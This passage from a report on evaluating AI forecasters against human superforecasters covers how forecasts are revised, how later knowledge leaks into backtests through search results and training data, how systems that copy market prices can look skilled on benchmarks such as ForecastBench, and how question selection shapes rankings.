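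The average probability that the models gave to the correct answer rose from 52.1% to 68.7% when the writer knew the outcome, but only from 51.9% to 56.6% when it did not. About 72% of the apparent response to evidence therefore disappeared. A check had found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of cases, so the writer probably gave the answer away mainly through which facts it chose and emphasized. The smaller rise does not prove that the models underreacted, because a writer who does not know the outcome may miss the facts that matter.

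Jenkins and Cardei also show why the size of a change is a poor measure of updating skill. A model that initially gives the correct answer a 90% probability can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 50% can gain 50. Ranking models by how far they move therefore penalises good first forecasts, much as it would penalise the human forecasters who made small revisions. When they allowed for each model's starting accuracy, the link between its early progress and its final accuracy became about three times as strong.

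Other evidence suggests that models are too cautious when they should be nearly certain. In the validation data of Halawi and colleagues, events that the system rated very likely happened more often than it forecast, and events that it rated very unlikely happened less often. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models given news and market prices were usually more cautious than the market about outcomes that then occurred. This is weaker evidence because it includes only outcomes that happened, for which any caution looks like a mistake.

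Developers can also build updating into a system. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an event by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen moves a forecast from 50% to 80%. If a second article reports the same facts and the system treats them as new, the forecast rises to 94%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that keeps a summary of the evidence it has already used, and a Bayesian variant that consults this summary to reduce double counting. Removing the summary from that variant worsened its Brier score by 0.006, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.012 to a worsening of 0.029. The method updates a forecast after each search, so its results provide little evidence of how well a system would maintain a forecast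 for months.

An older experiment in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* measured how GPT-4 and Claude 2 revised their forecasts after seeing the human median rather than news. The timing varied so much that the researchers warned against comparing the accuracy of these forecasts with the accuracy of those in their first study.

### One forecast or a maintained one

An evaluator can separate skill at one moment from the value of keeping a forecast up to date. Let G be the gain from revising, meaning the score a forecaster would have had by leaving the first forecast unchanged minus the actual daily average. Then

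D(daily average) = D(first forecast) + G(human) − G(AI),

where D is the AI's loss minus the human's, as before. In the 100-day example, the AI's better first forecast contributes −0.09 and the human's revisions contribute 0.109. The AI never revised, so its gain is zero and the total is 0.019 in the human's favour. If the AI also revises, its gain is 0.054 and it wins by 0.035.

A finance ministry that reads one forecast before setting its budget should care about accuracy at that moment. A ministry that watches the probability of a recession all year also needs to know how much revising improves the forecasts. It might prefer an AI system that updates every night to a human panel that meets once a month, even if the AI's opening forecasts are worse. But if the evaluator's rules prevented the AI from revising, the zero in the formula does not measure what the system could have gained.

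To measure both quantities, the evaluator should keep every dated forecast and rerun the AI on a schedule fixed in advance, such as every Monday. Rerunning the AI whenever a human revises would give it a clue that something had happened. The evaluator should also report how often each side revised and what the revisions cost, because a panel that meets weekly costs more than one that meets once.

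Frequent reruns can produce random changes that look like updating. For a calibrated forecaster who starts at probability p₀ and follows a question until its outcome is known, the relation in the previous section, added up over all the revisions, gives

E[Σ(change in forecast)²] = p₀(1 − p₀).

The sum of squared changes includes the final jump to 0% or 100%, so it should average 0.25 for a forecaster who starts at 50%. A system that switches between 45% and 55% every hour adds 0.01 each time and reaches 0.25 after 25 hours, possibly without any news. If a system's total is regularly far above the expected amount, the evaluator should average several runs at each date before treating a change as a revision.

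ForecastBench has a single due date and FutureEval has a three-day window, so both mostly measure accuracy at one moment. Parity in either contest therefore does not show how an AI system that reruns every night would compare with a panel that revises its forecasts for months.

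## Can tests on past events keep later knowledge away from the AI?

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet, but it can take months or years to learn the answers. Researchers therefore often run backtests. They take resolved questions, choose a past forecast date and try to limit the AI to information from before that date. They can then score a new model immediately and compare its forecasts with those people made at the time.

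A backtest compares an AI's forecasts of past events with forecasts people made before the outcomes were known. The AI might already know the outcomes, because its training text or search results may include material from after the supposed forecast date. This temporal leakage gives the AI a later information date than the humans. Since leakage normally helps only the AI, a loss to the humans is stronger evidence about its relative skill than a win. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, trace leakage to the choice of questions, search engines and training cutoffs.

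### Questions that reveal their own answers

Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and already has the answer. It must be Yes, because nobody in 2035 could rule out a discovery in the next five years. A forecaster can use the same reasoning in a backtest. For example, a 2025 backtest might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the forecaster could work out that the answer was No.

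Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in Tao and colleagues' dataset. For example, a question asking whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only as Yes. Early resolution has a small effect on Halawi and colleagues' result. If the 3.8% were otherwise typical questions, answering all of them perfectly would improve the system's Brier score by about 0.007, while the system trails the human crowd by 0.030.

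Evaluators can prevent this by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test, but that leaves fewer questions. This filter also doesn't help when researchers write the questions afterwards from news reports, because news covers what happened more than what did not. One dataset written this way asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers picked the right answer to more than 80% of the questions in that dataset.

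### Search results from after the forecast date

Search engines let users limit results by date, but the limits are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only results from before October. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until October.

Even when pages are correctly dated, search results can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date had no strong political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology. These ranking effects are harder to prove than a wrongly dated page, because nobody can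 rerun the search engine of 2018.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date limits fail. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched for pages from before the question opened and collected about 100. A language model then rated how much later information each page revealed. Google returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of questions, and at least one that directly revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same rating 76% of the time, and most disagreements were by one step on the scale.

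One of the questions, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile-tracking page from 2017 with entries up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page does not always help, since one page that gave 2020 as its last update described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A forecaster can also learn from what a page omits. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, a forecaster can infer that none began by 2024.

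To measure the effect of leaks, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. The full difference of 0.134 would overstate the effect on a typical backtest, because the researchers used only questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, and they removed the clean pages, which outnumbered the leaky ones by about 15 to one. If scores improved by 0.134 on 41% of questions and didn't change on the rest, the average would improve by 0.055, which is still nearly twice the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd.

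Some evaluators filter out pages that mention later events. The filter misses some of these pages, and it can also make a question too easy. If an article pointed to the wrong answer and was later updated to mention new events, the filter removes it, even though the original version would have misled a forecaster at the time. A better solution is to search only copies of pages saved before the question resolved. Even then, if a current search engine ranks those copies, its ranking can reflect later events.

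### What a model remembers

A model's training data can also include the outcome. Developers publish a training cutoff date to warn users about outdated answers. They do not guarantee that the model has no later information, though evaluators often assume this. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and answered that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. Later rounds of training and a developer's standing instructions to the model can also add newer facts. The model's release date is a safer limit if the developer does not update those instructions afterwards.

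Statistical agencies also revise economic figures after first publishing them. A person forecasting in 2014 had only the first estimate of recent growth, while a model may have been trained on the revised one. *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), tested what Claude Sonnet 3.5 could recall without a search tool. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for annualised quarterly GDP growth. When asked for the first published GDP figure, it gave answers that resembled a mix of about two-thirds first figure and one-third revised figure.

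The researchers also told the model to ignore data from after the quarter in question. Its errors were still related to how far growth in the next quarter differed from what professional forecasters had expected. This relationship appeared only after they allowed for recent growth and the professionals' forecasts, so they call the evidence preliminary.

The model also made mistakes about which data a forecaster would have had on a given day. Crane and colleagues asked it, for each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, what the latest available figure was for each of 13 economic series. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one series named a figure that was not out yet. For example, it dated the January 2015 release of the US jobs report to 2 January, a week early. Even more often, it missed figures that were already out. A model imitating a forecaster from 2014 may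 therefore use information that doesn't match what was available on any single date. These results are for one model from 2024, and newer ones may reproduce both the figures and the dates more accurately.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only knowledge from before a chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models and about 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 resolved after all of them. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and an instruction with a January 2023 cutoff closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

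The failure was sometimes obvious, as when one model gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratification votes held that year. It was usually harder to spot. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of explanations contained no reference to later information, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067). An evaluator therefore cannot show that a backtest is free of later knowledge by reading the explanations.

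Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder by using the Metaculus community's early forecasts, which had similar Brier scores on the earlier questions (0.232) and the later ones (0.243). But those forecasters had current news, while a model that followed the instruction would have used information only up to January 2023. That was less than a year and a half before the earlier questions resolved and at least two years before the later ones, so such a model should have done worse on the later set anyway. The remaining gap therefore probably overstates how badly the instruction failed.

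Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of the year, scored 0.136. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have memorised. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have remembered the outcomes or only the news leading up to them, but the instruction prohibited using either.

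*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, uses a test that does not depend on question difficulty. Three models were given US figures for interest rates, inflation and growth, and asked for forecasts a year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the true date, and the other gave the same figures with a date in February 2030. Both versions told the model to ignore its own knowledge from three years before the true date onward. A model that followed this instruction should give similar forecasts in both cases.

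All three models failed the test for all three variables, with the largest differences around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008, they usually described the start of a recession when the prompt gave the true date. When it gave the 2030 date, they put more weight on inflation and forecast higher growth and interest rates. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with later knowledge, since one model's growth forecasts also changed with the month in the prompt. But in most of the cases that Eliseev and Seleznev checked, switching from one future date to another changed the forecasts much less than replacing the true date did. The test detects a problem but does not measure how much later knowledge improves a model's score.

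Software can also enforce a date limit. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes TimeSPEC, a system that checks the claims behind a forecast and uses only those it can verify date from before the limit. In tests on stock rankings, basketball salaries and legal cases, accuracy fell most on the tasks that relied most on later information. Even with such a system, later knowledge might influence which claims are chosen, as probably happened with the evidence summaries in Jenkins and Cardei's experiment.

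### Measuring leakage and adjusting the score

Evaluators who cannot remove leakage can try to estimate it. The usual check is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and take better scores on the earlier ones as a sign of leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can find leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale after allowing for the crowd's accuracy. Models legitimately know more about the months near their cutoff, and this knowledge becomes outdated. Over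 a shorter period common to all five, the gaps shrank to 0.017 or less.

Let m be a model's average Brier score in a backtest and m₀ the score it would have had with legitimate knowledge only. The benefit from leakage is

B = m₀ − m,

and the leakage-adjusted score is m + B. A backtest shows only m. If m is 0.10, B could be anything from 0 to 0.90, and adding more questions of the same kind would not narrow the range. The evaluator needs some outside reference, and Zhang and Stadie propose two.

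Evaluators can use the model's training cutoff to estimate leakage. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If so, the amount by which scores suddenly worsen at that date measures the leakage just before it. This works only if the published cutoff is roughly correct. It is also little help in estimating leakage on questions that resolved a year earlier, unless the evaluator assumes a particular curve for how knowledge fades.

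The other reference is a second model with no leakage over the period. Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, while the second model goes from 0.17 to 0.20 on the same questions. The tested model worsened by 0.08 and the second by 0.03, so B is 0.05 and the adjusted score is 0.17. This assumes that, without leakage, both models would have worsened equally. That is usually false if the second model is much weaker, because a weaker model makes less use of recent knowledge. For the model Qwen3.5, the estimate of B was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the reference and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, though neither differed significantly from zero.

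Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. If a model would forecast 40% without that memory and the event happens, its Brier score would be 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. That reduction is three-quarters of what the model would gain from knowing the answer. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth lowers its original score b₀ by b₀w(2 − w). Leakage therefore helps most on surprising outcomes, where the original score would have been poor.

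Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by training two copies of a model on the same text and giving one copy extra documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. The advantage of the copy with the extra documents grew with their number, reaching 0.063 with 64 per question. The cutoff method placed the leakage at the right date but estimated it at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Part of the overestimate came from the planted outcomes, 83% of which were No. The copy that read them learned to lean towards No, which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and the jump at the cutoff larger.

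Among real models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), relative to forecasts that related models had submitted before the answers existed. This is fairly strong evidence of leakage, but it relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and dates at which no jump should occur gave values of up to 0.048 in size. A comparison with models from other companies gave 0.034, which was not significant, possibly because those models had memorised some of the same outcomes. The 0.078 figure applies only near the cutoff, so an evaluator should not add it to GPT-5.5's score for a whole backtest.

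Five other models showed no significant leakage after adjustment, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. The superforecasters' lead in ForecastBench's 2024 round was 0.026, so undetected leakage could still reverse a comparison that close. The methods also would not correct for search results that reveal later information, because they cover only what a model learned in training.

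### What live tests solve and what they cost

Live tests such as ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid these problems because no model can have memorised an outcome that has not happened yet, and systems can search the web without a date limit.

The main drawback of a live comparison is the wait. A question about next year's inflation takes more than a year to score, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Evaluators can ask about next week instead, but accuracy on one-week forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead. A live comparison also needs people to forecast the new questions, while a backtest can reuse old human forecasts.

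Small samples are the other difficulty. Eliseev and Seleznev note that too little economic data has appeared since the release of current models to judge their forecasts with confidence. A monthly statistic provides only 12 outcomes a year. For questions scored with the Brier score, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D is roughly

n = (2.8σ/D)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in scores on a single question. If σ is 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.026 takes about 460 independent questions, and detecting 0.005 takes about 12,500. With the 99 questions that Metaculus' Pros answered in spring 2026, the smallest difference that a test could reliably detect would be about 0.056.

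Backtests on recent questions can partly solve this problem, but there are few such questions. Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest questions they cannot have seen. A comparison of several models can use only questions that resolved after the latest of their cutoffs.

Evaluators can reuse a live question later if they save the relevant web pages on the day it opens. A model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) were already public that day cannot contain the outcome, so researchers can rerun it on the saved pages to compare prompts or ways of combining forecasts. They cannot use the same questions to test a model released after the answers were known.

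## What if the AI has seen the human forecast?

In a live test, an AI system can't see the outcomes, but it can still see other people's forecasts. ForecastBench supplies the freeze value with each market question on its Tournament leaderboard, and a system with a search tool can look up prices itself. In August 2026, a one-line program that repeated the freeze value would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on that leaderboard on market questions, according to Dominus, a pseudonymous author who published the code behind the analysis. The program would do this by copying traders' forecasts, without using any other information about the events.

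### Why the price is the right baseline

Suppose an AI system and a human panel both see a price mᵢ before they forecast question i. A forecaster's added value is the price's average loss minus the forecaster's own:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ [L(mᵢ, oᵢ) − L(fᵢ, oᵢ)],

where fᵢ is the forecaster's probability. A forecaster who improves on the price has a positive V, and one who repeats it has a V of exactly zero. The difference between the two sides is then

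D = V(human) − V(AI).

If the panel improves on the price by 0.005, the one-line program trails the panel by the same amount, and detecting so small a gap takes thousands of questions. A tie between AI and humans can therefore mean that the AI forecasts as well as they do, or that the humans added little to the price and the AI repeated it. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by comparing each side with the price. Comparing them with a baseline of always answering 50% doesn't help, because the price alone easily beats it.

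Paleka and colleagues call a contest between a language model and a market circular if the model can copy the market. The human forecasts may also be in the model's training data. For example, people on Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their bets. A model trained a year later could have learned both the odds and the arguments. Human forecasters can read the same pages, but they usually have an incentive to beat the crowd. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving the AI the market price and scoring only its advantage over the crowd.

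### How closely GPT-4.5 followed the prices

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led all other models, including several newer ones, on ForecastBench's market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the supplied price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

The exact matches and the small distances are better evidence of copying than the correlation is. Market prices run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so forecasts can differ from them by several points and still correlate almost perfectly. If prices had a standard deviation of 35 points and a system's forecasts differed from them at random by about four points, the correlation would also be 0.994. A system that moved every price a fifth of the way towards 50% would have a correlation of 1 but would match only prices of exactly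 50%.

Two forecasters can also agree because both are well informed. Many market prices are close to 0% or 100%, and a competent forecaster who had never seen them would often give similar numbers. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine were above 0.99. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its questions. Dominus warns that this resemblance does not show how a system produced its forecasts. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, so it is unclear whether an entry used the freeze value, looked up a live price or reached a similar number on its own.

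Supplying the market price also makes progress harder to see, because a model that starts from an accurate price has less room to improve. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year among models that saw the price and by 0.036 a year among models that did not.

### What the price adds, and what forecasters add to it

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the freeze value in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs across 30 runs. Including the freeze value raised the score in 29 of them, and the median gain was 15.7 points on the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50. The table compares these models with the leading forecasters, using index values adjusted for question difficulty.

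| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions | Distance from the shown price |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | −19.4 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | −2.8 |
| The shown price, repeated | 70.9 | 0 |
| The market price on the due date | 72.3 | +1.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | +4.7 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | +5.7 |

Without the price, the models did little better than always answering 50%. When they were given the price, their adjustments to it lowered their scores on average.

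Human judgement may account for only part of the gain. These models had no access to news, so the price also gave them more recent information, up to the day the organisers froze the questions. A model with a good search tool might gain much less from seeing the price. An evaluator could separate the two effects by giving one copy of a model the price and another copy the news up to the same day.

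The superforecasters saw the price too, since the human survey showed it on all 90 of its market questions. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving towards a more confident crowd. AI systems that received the price therefore had no special advantage over them. But ForecastBench has no superforecaster forecasts made without the price, so its data can't be used to compare how well humans and AI systems forecast market questions independently. Comparing the superforecasters with the models on the Baseline leaderboard, which do not receive prices, would favour the humans.

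When many forecasters are tested, some will also appear to beat the market price by luck. Dominus tested 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

Dominus overstates the result by describing these 442 as worse than the price they were shown. The test compared them with the market price on the due date, which nobody had been shown and which was more accurate than the freeze value. The one-line program could have been among the 442 if it had answered enough questions. In the direct comparison with the shown price, 204 of 273 entries did not score above it. Another 35 scored above the shown price but not above the due-date price, and 34 scored above both. These counts don't account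 for luck.

Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median beat the due-date price before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the forecaster had no real advantage.) Dominus argues that both deserve the uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as a reference group in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it ranked above the superforecasters on overlapping data. The uncorrected test left 90 entries that might be as good as the market. If none of them had a real advantage and their results were independent, the best would reach a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time.

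A system that copied a single market price should score about 71, or about 72 with live prices, so copying could explain Cassi's score only by luck. Good Judgment suggests that top systems may be "aggregating market prices with extra steps". This is harder to rule out, because several markets often cover the same event, and their average may be more accurate than any one of them. Testing Cassi with all market prices blocked would help settle the question.

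### Simulated economists and the survey they imitate

The same problem arises with numerical forecasts in surveys of economists. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o mini to imitate a quarterly survey of about forty economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. For each panellist, the prompt gave a professional background, the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. From 1999 to 2023, the simulated median was more accurate than the human one for most series one and four quarters ahead, often by a small margin. Four quarters ahead, its average error for the unemployment rate was 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.94 for the economists.

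Hansen and colleagues reason that economists know things missing from the data, such as context from their own industries, and that the model gets some of this knowledge from last quarter's median forecast. To see how much each input mattered, they removed the backgrounds, then the current data as well, and finally the past medians. The table shows the resulting errors as multiples of the error with the full prompt.

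| Removed from the prompt | Real GDP, current quarter | Real GDP, four quarters ahead | Unemployment, current quarter | Unemployment, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Backgrounds and current data | 1.37 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Backgrounds, current data and past medians | 7.57 | 1.53 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The paper's introduction states that leaving out the past medians raised the error for real GDP by 53–757%. The upper figure should be 657%, because the error became 7.57 times as large. Both figures also come from the last row, where all three inputs had been removed. Going from the second row to the third, which removes only the medians, multiplies the error by about 5.5 for the current quarter and 1.4 for four quarters ahead.

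Even these multiples probably overstate what the economists' judgement contributed, because by the second row the medians were the only economic figures left in the prompt. Real GDP is an amount in billions of dollars, so a model given no figures must draw the size of the economy from its training before it can forecast a change. A better test would remove the medians and keep the current data.

For unemployment, consumer price inflation and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, removing all three inputs raised the error by only 7–13%. The model may have remembered these series, so this does not show that it could forecast them unaided. Hansen and colleagues also asked the model to recall the true values without giving it any data. Its errors were 0.91 to 1.09 times those of its fully informed current-quarter estimates for these three series, but 38 times as large for real GDP.

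The model could not have memorised the results for 2024, which came after its training data. In forecasts one quarter ahead that year, the human median was more accurate on unemployment, consumer prices and Treasury bills, while the simulated median was more accurate on real GDP. Four quarters are too few to establish a difference. Hansen and colleagues conclude that language models should supplement human forecasters, not replace them. If the survey stopped, the model would lose one of its inputs.

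### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

Interest-rate decisions are a useful test because they have a public market price and a long superforecasting record. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters forecast the US Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary of the article, this was a backtest with controls on the information available to the model, and the AI did about as well as the market.

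The AI's explanations suggest why it matched the market. A week before the September 2025 meeting, the system listed as its starting points the betting site Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. A system that starts from market prices and adds nothing should match the market. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs and improve upon it".

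Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will always move when the market moves, and so cannot resist an overreaction. The September 2025 forecasts do not fully fit that description, because the AI dipped below 90% before the rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. Departing from the market price made the AI's forecast worse. With illustrative values of 92% for the market and 89% for the AI, their Brier scores would be 0.006 and 0.012, compared with 0 for the superforecasters' forecast of 100%. Such small differences on one decision are weak evidence about skill, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

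There is more evidence that superforecasters improve on the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found them 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024–25. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes another that found them more accurate in 2023 too. The company sells these forecasts and chose which articles to promote, but a journalist at the newspaper did the calculations. Futures prices are public, so the superforecasters could also have used them. The 30% therefore measures how much they improved on the market, which the AI failed to do.

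### When copying is legitimate

One reply to the criticism of copying is that forecasters should use the best information available. A finance ministry deciding when to borrow wants an accurate probability of a rate cut and has no reason to prefer one made without looking at the futures market. Forbidding AI systems to look at prices would make them less useful and hold them to a rule that human forecasters do not follow.

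The reply is right about practical accuracy, which is the accuracy of the forecast a user would receive, with every source allowed. A system that copies an accurate market price deserves its good score on this measure. But the ministry can read the price for free, so it should decide whether to pay for the system based on added value. Most ForecastBench entries fail by that standard, at least on market questions.

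For many decisions, there is no market price for an AI to copy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A ministry that wants to know whether a new port will open on time needs a system with independent skill, meaning accuracy without access to anyone else's forecast. A good score from a system that had seen market prices is weak evidence of that skill.

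A system that forecasts independently can be useful even when it is less accurate than the market. Suppose the market price is typically 10 percentage points from the best possible forecast, an AI that has not seen the price is typically 15 points away, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average puts 69% of the weight on the market and 31% on the AI. It lowers the expected squared error by almost a third, from 0.0100 for the market alone to 0.0069. Averaging in an AI forecast that merely copied the price would not reduce the error. An evaluator who only ranked the market and the independent AI by accuracy would reject the AI and miss this improvement.

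Evaluators can measure how strongly a system relies on a price by running it with and without one. If it forecasts 40% alone and 67% after seeing a price of 70%, it has moved 27 of the 30 points towards the price, a weight of 90%. A high weight can be reasonable, since the price should get a weight of 69% in the example above, but it becomes a problem when the evaluator presents the result as independent forecasting.

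To measure the independent skill of both humans and AI, the human panel would also have to forecast before seeing any price. Panellists could then see the price and record a second answer, which would measure their added value on the same questions. An AI system that can search may find the price even if the evaluator withholds the freeze value, because news articles often quote betting odds. The evaluator would also have to block market sites and filter out those articles. ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard avoids this problem by allowing no search tools, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

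## How does the choice of questions affect who wins?

In April 2026, AI forecasters were level with superforecasters on one ForecastBench leaderboard and well behind on another. New systems first appear on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median there in March, and one still did in mid-April. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that on the Tournament leaderboard's market questions, superforecasters scored 80.3 on the Brier Index and the best AI system scored 75.8. These scores are equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI's average squared error was about 50% larger.

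Good Judgment attributes the fall of the other three models to noise. A system joins the preliminary leaderboard once 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits, so its first ranking depends almost entirely on one-week forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these early rankings robust, but when many systems enter, the top ones have usually had some luck, and a few will fall back. AI regained its lead on dataset questions, and by July 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that board. The institute dates AI's parity on dataset questions to May 2026 and the first AI lead on market questions to July.

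### How questions enter a contest

ForecastBench's organisers choose questions by fixed rules rather than by hand. Karger and colleagues describe a bank of 2,060 market questions and 4,375 dataset questions in 2024. They took market questions with active trading and used a language model to remove low-quality ones. They then aimed to draw the same number from each of nine sources, spread evenly over topics. This stops the largest source from dominating, but it makes some questions much more likely to appear than others. The bank held 3,220 questions from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, and 166 from FRED, a collection of economic series, so an average FRED question was about 19 times as likely to be in the contest as an average ACLED question. This helps forecasters who are good at economics.

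Metaculus staff write FutureEval's questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). For *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), AI agents wrote 292 candidate questions, and the researchers released 254 of them. The researchers also used software to rank Polymarket's markets by trading volume, and experts chose from the top candidates. The horizons ran from two days to six months, and no more than two questions could concern the same conflict theatre. Experts can reject badly worded questions, but they may also unintentionally favour the kind of question that suits one side.

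The form of a question matters too. ForecastBench's 2024 round included combination questions, which asked models for the chance that two events would both happen, that only the first would, and so on. With these questions included, the superforecasters' lead over the best model grew from 0.026 to 0.054. The superforecasters had not answered them, so Karger and colleagues calculated their answers by multiplying their probabilities for the separate events, as if the events were independent. The models would probably have done better if the researchers had calculated their answers the same way. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from the models' mistakes in combining probabilities.

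### Which questions resolve in time

Questions that resolve early are not typical of the full set. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's resolved questions are mostly dataset questions with short horizons. Dominus found that only 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026.

Questions with distant deadlines can temporarily favour forecasters who give high probabilities. Suppose ten questions ask whether different events will happen by 2030, and by 2027 two of the events have happened while the other eight questions remain open. On the two resolved questions, a forecaster who gave every event 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, and one who gave every event 40% has 0.36. If the other eight events don't happen by 2030, the final scores are 0.16 and 0.20, so the forecaster who gave 20% wins.

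In the original 2024 results, Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. This let them include questions that were still open, but it favoured forecasters who agreed with the crowd, even if the crowd turned out to be wrong. Under that rule, the superforecasters scored 0.074 on 76 market questions. On the 57 questions that had resolved by August 2026, they scored 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100.

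### Skipped and missing forecasts

Forecasters who can choose their questions can raise their average score without forecasting any better. Suppose someone beats the competition by 10 points on half the questions and loses by 10 points on the rest. Their average is zero if they answer everything, but 10 if they answer only the half they win. If the organiser adds up points instead, skipping a likely loss still helps, but skipping a likely win lowers the total. The developer of one leading bot estimated that it had lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

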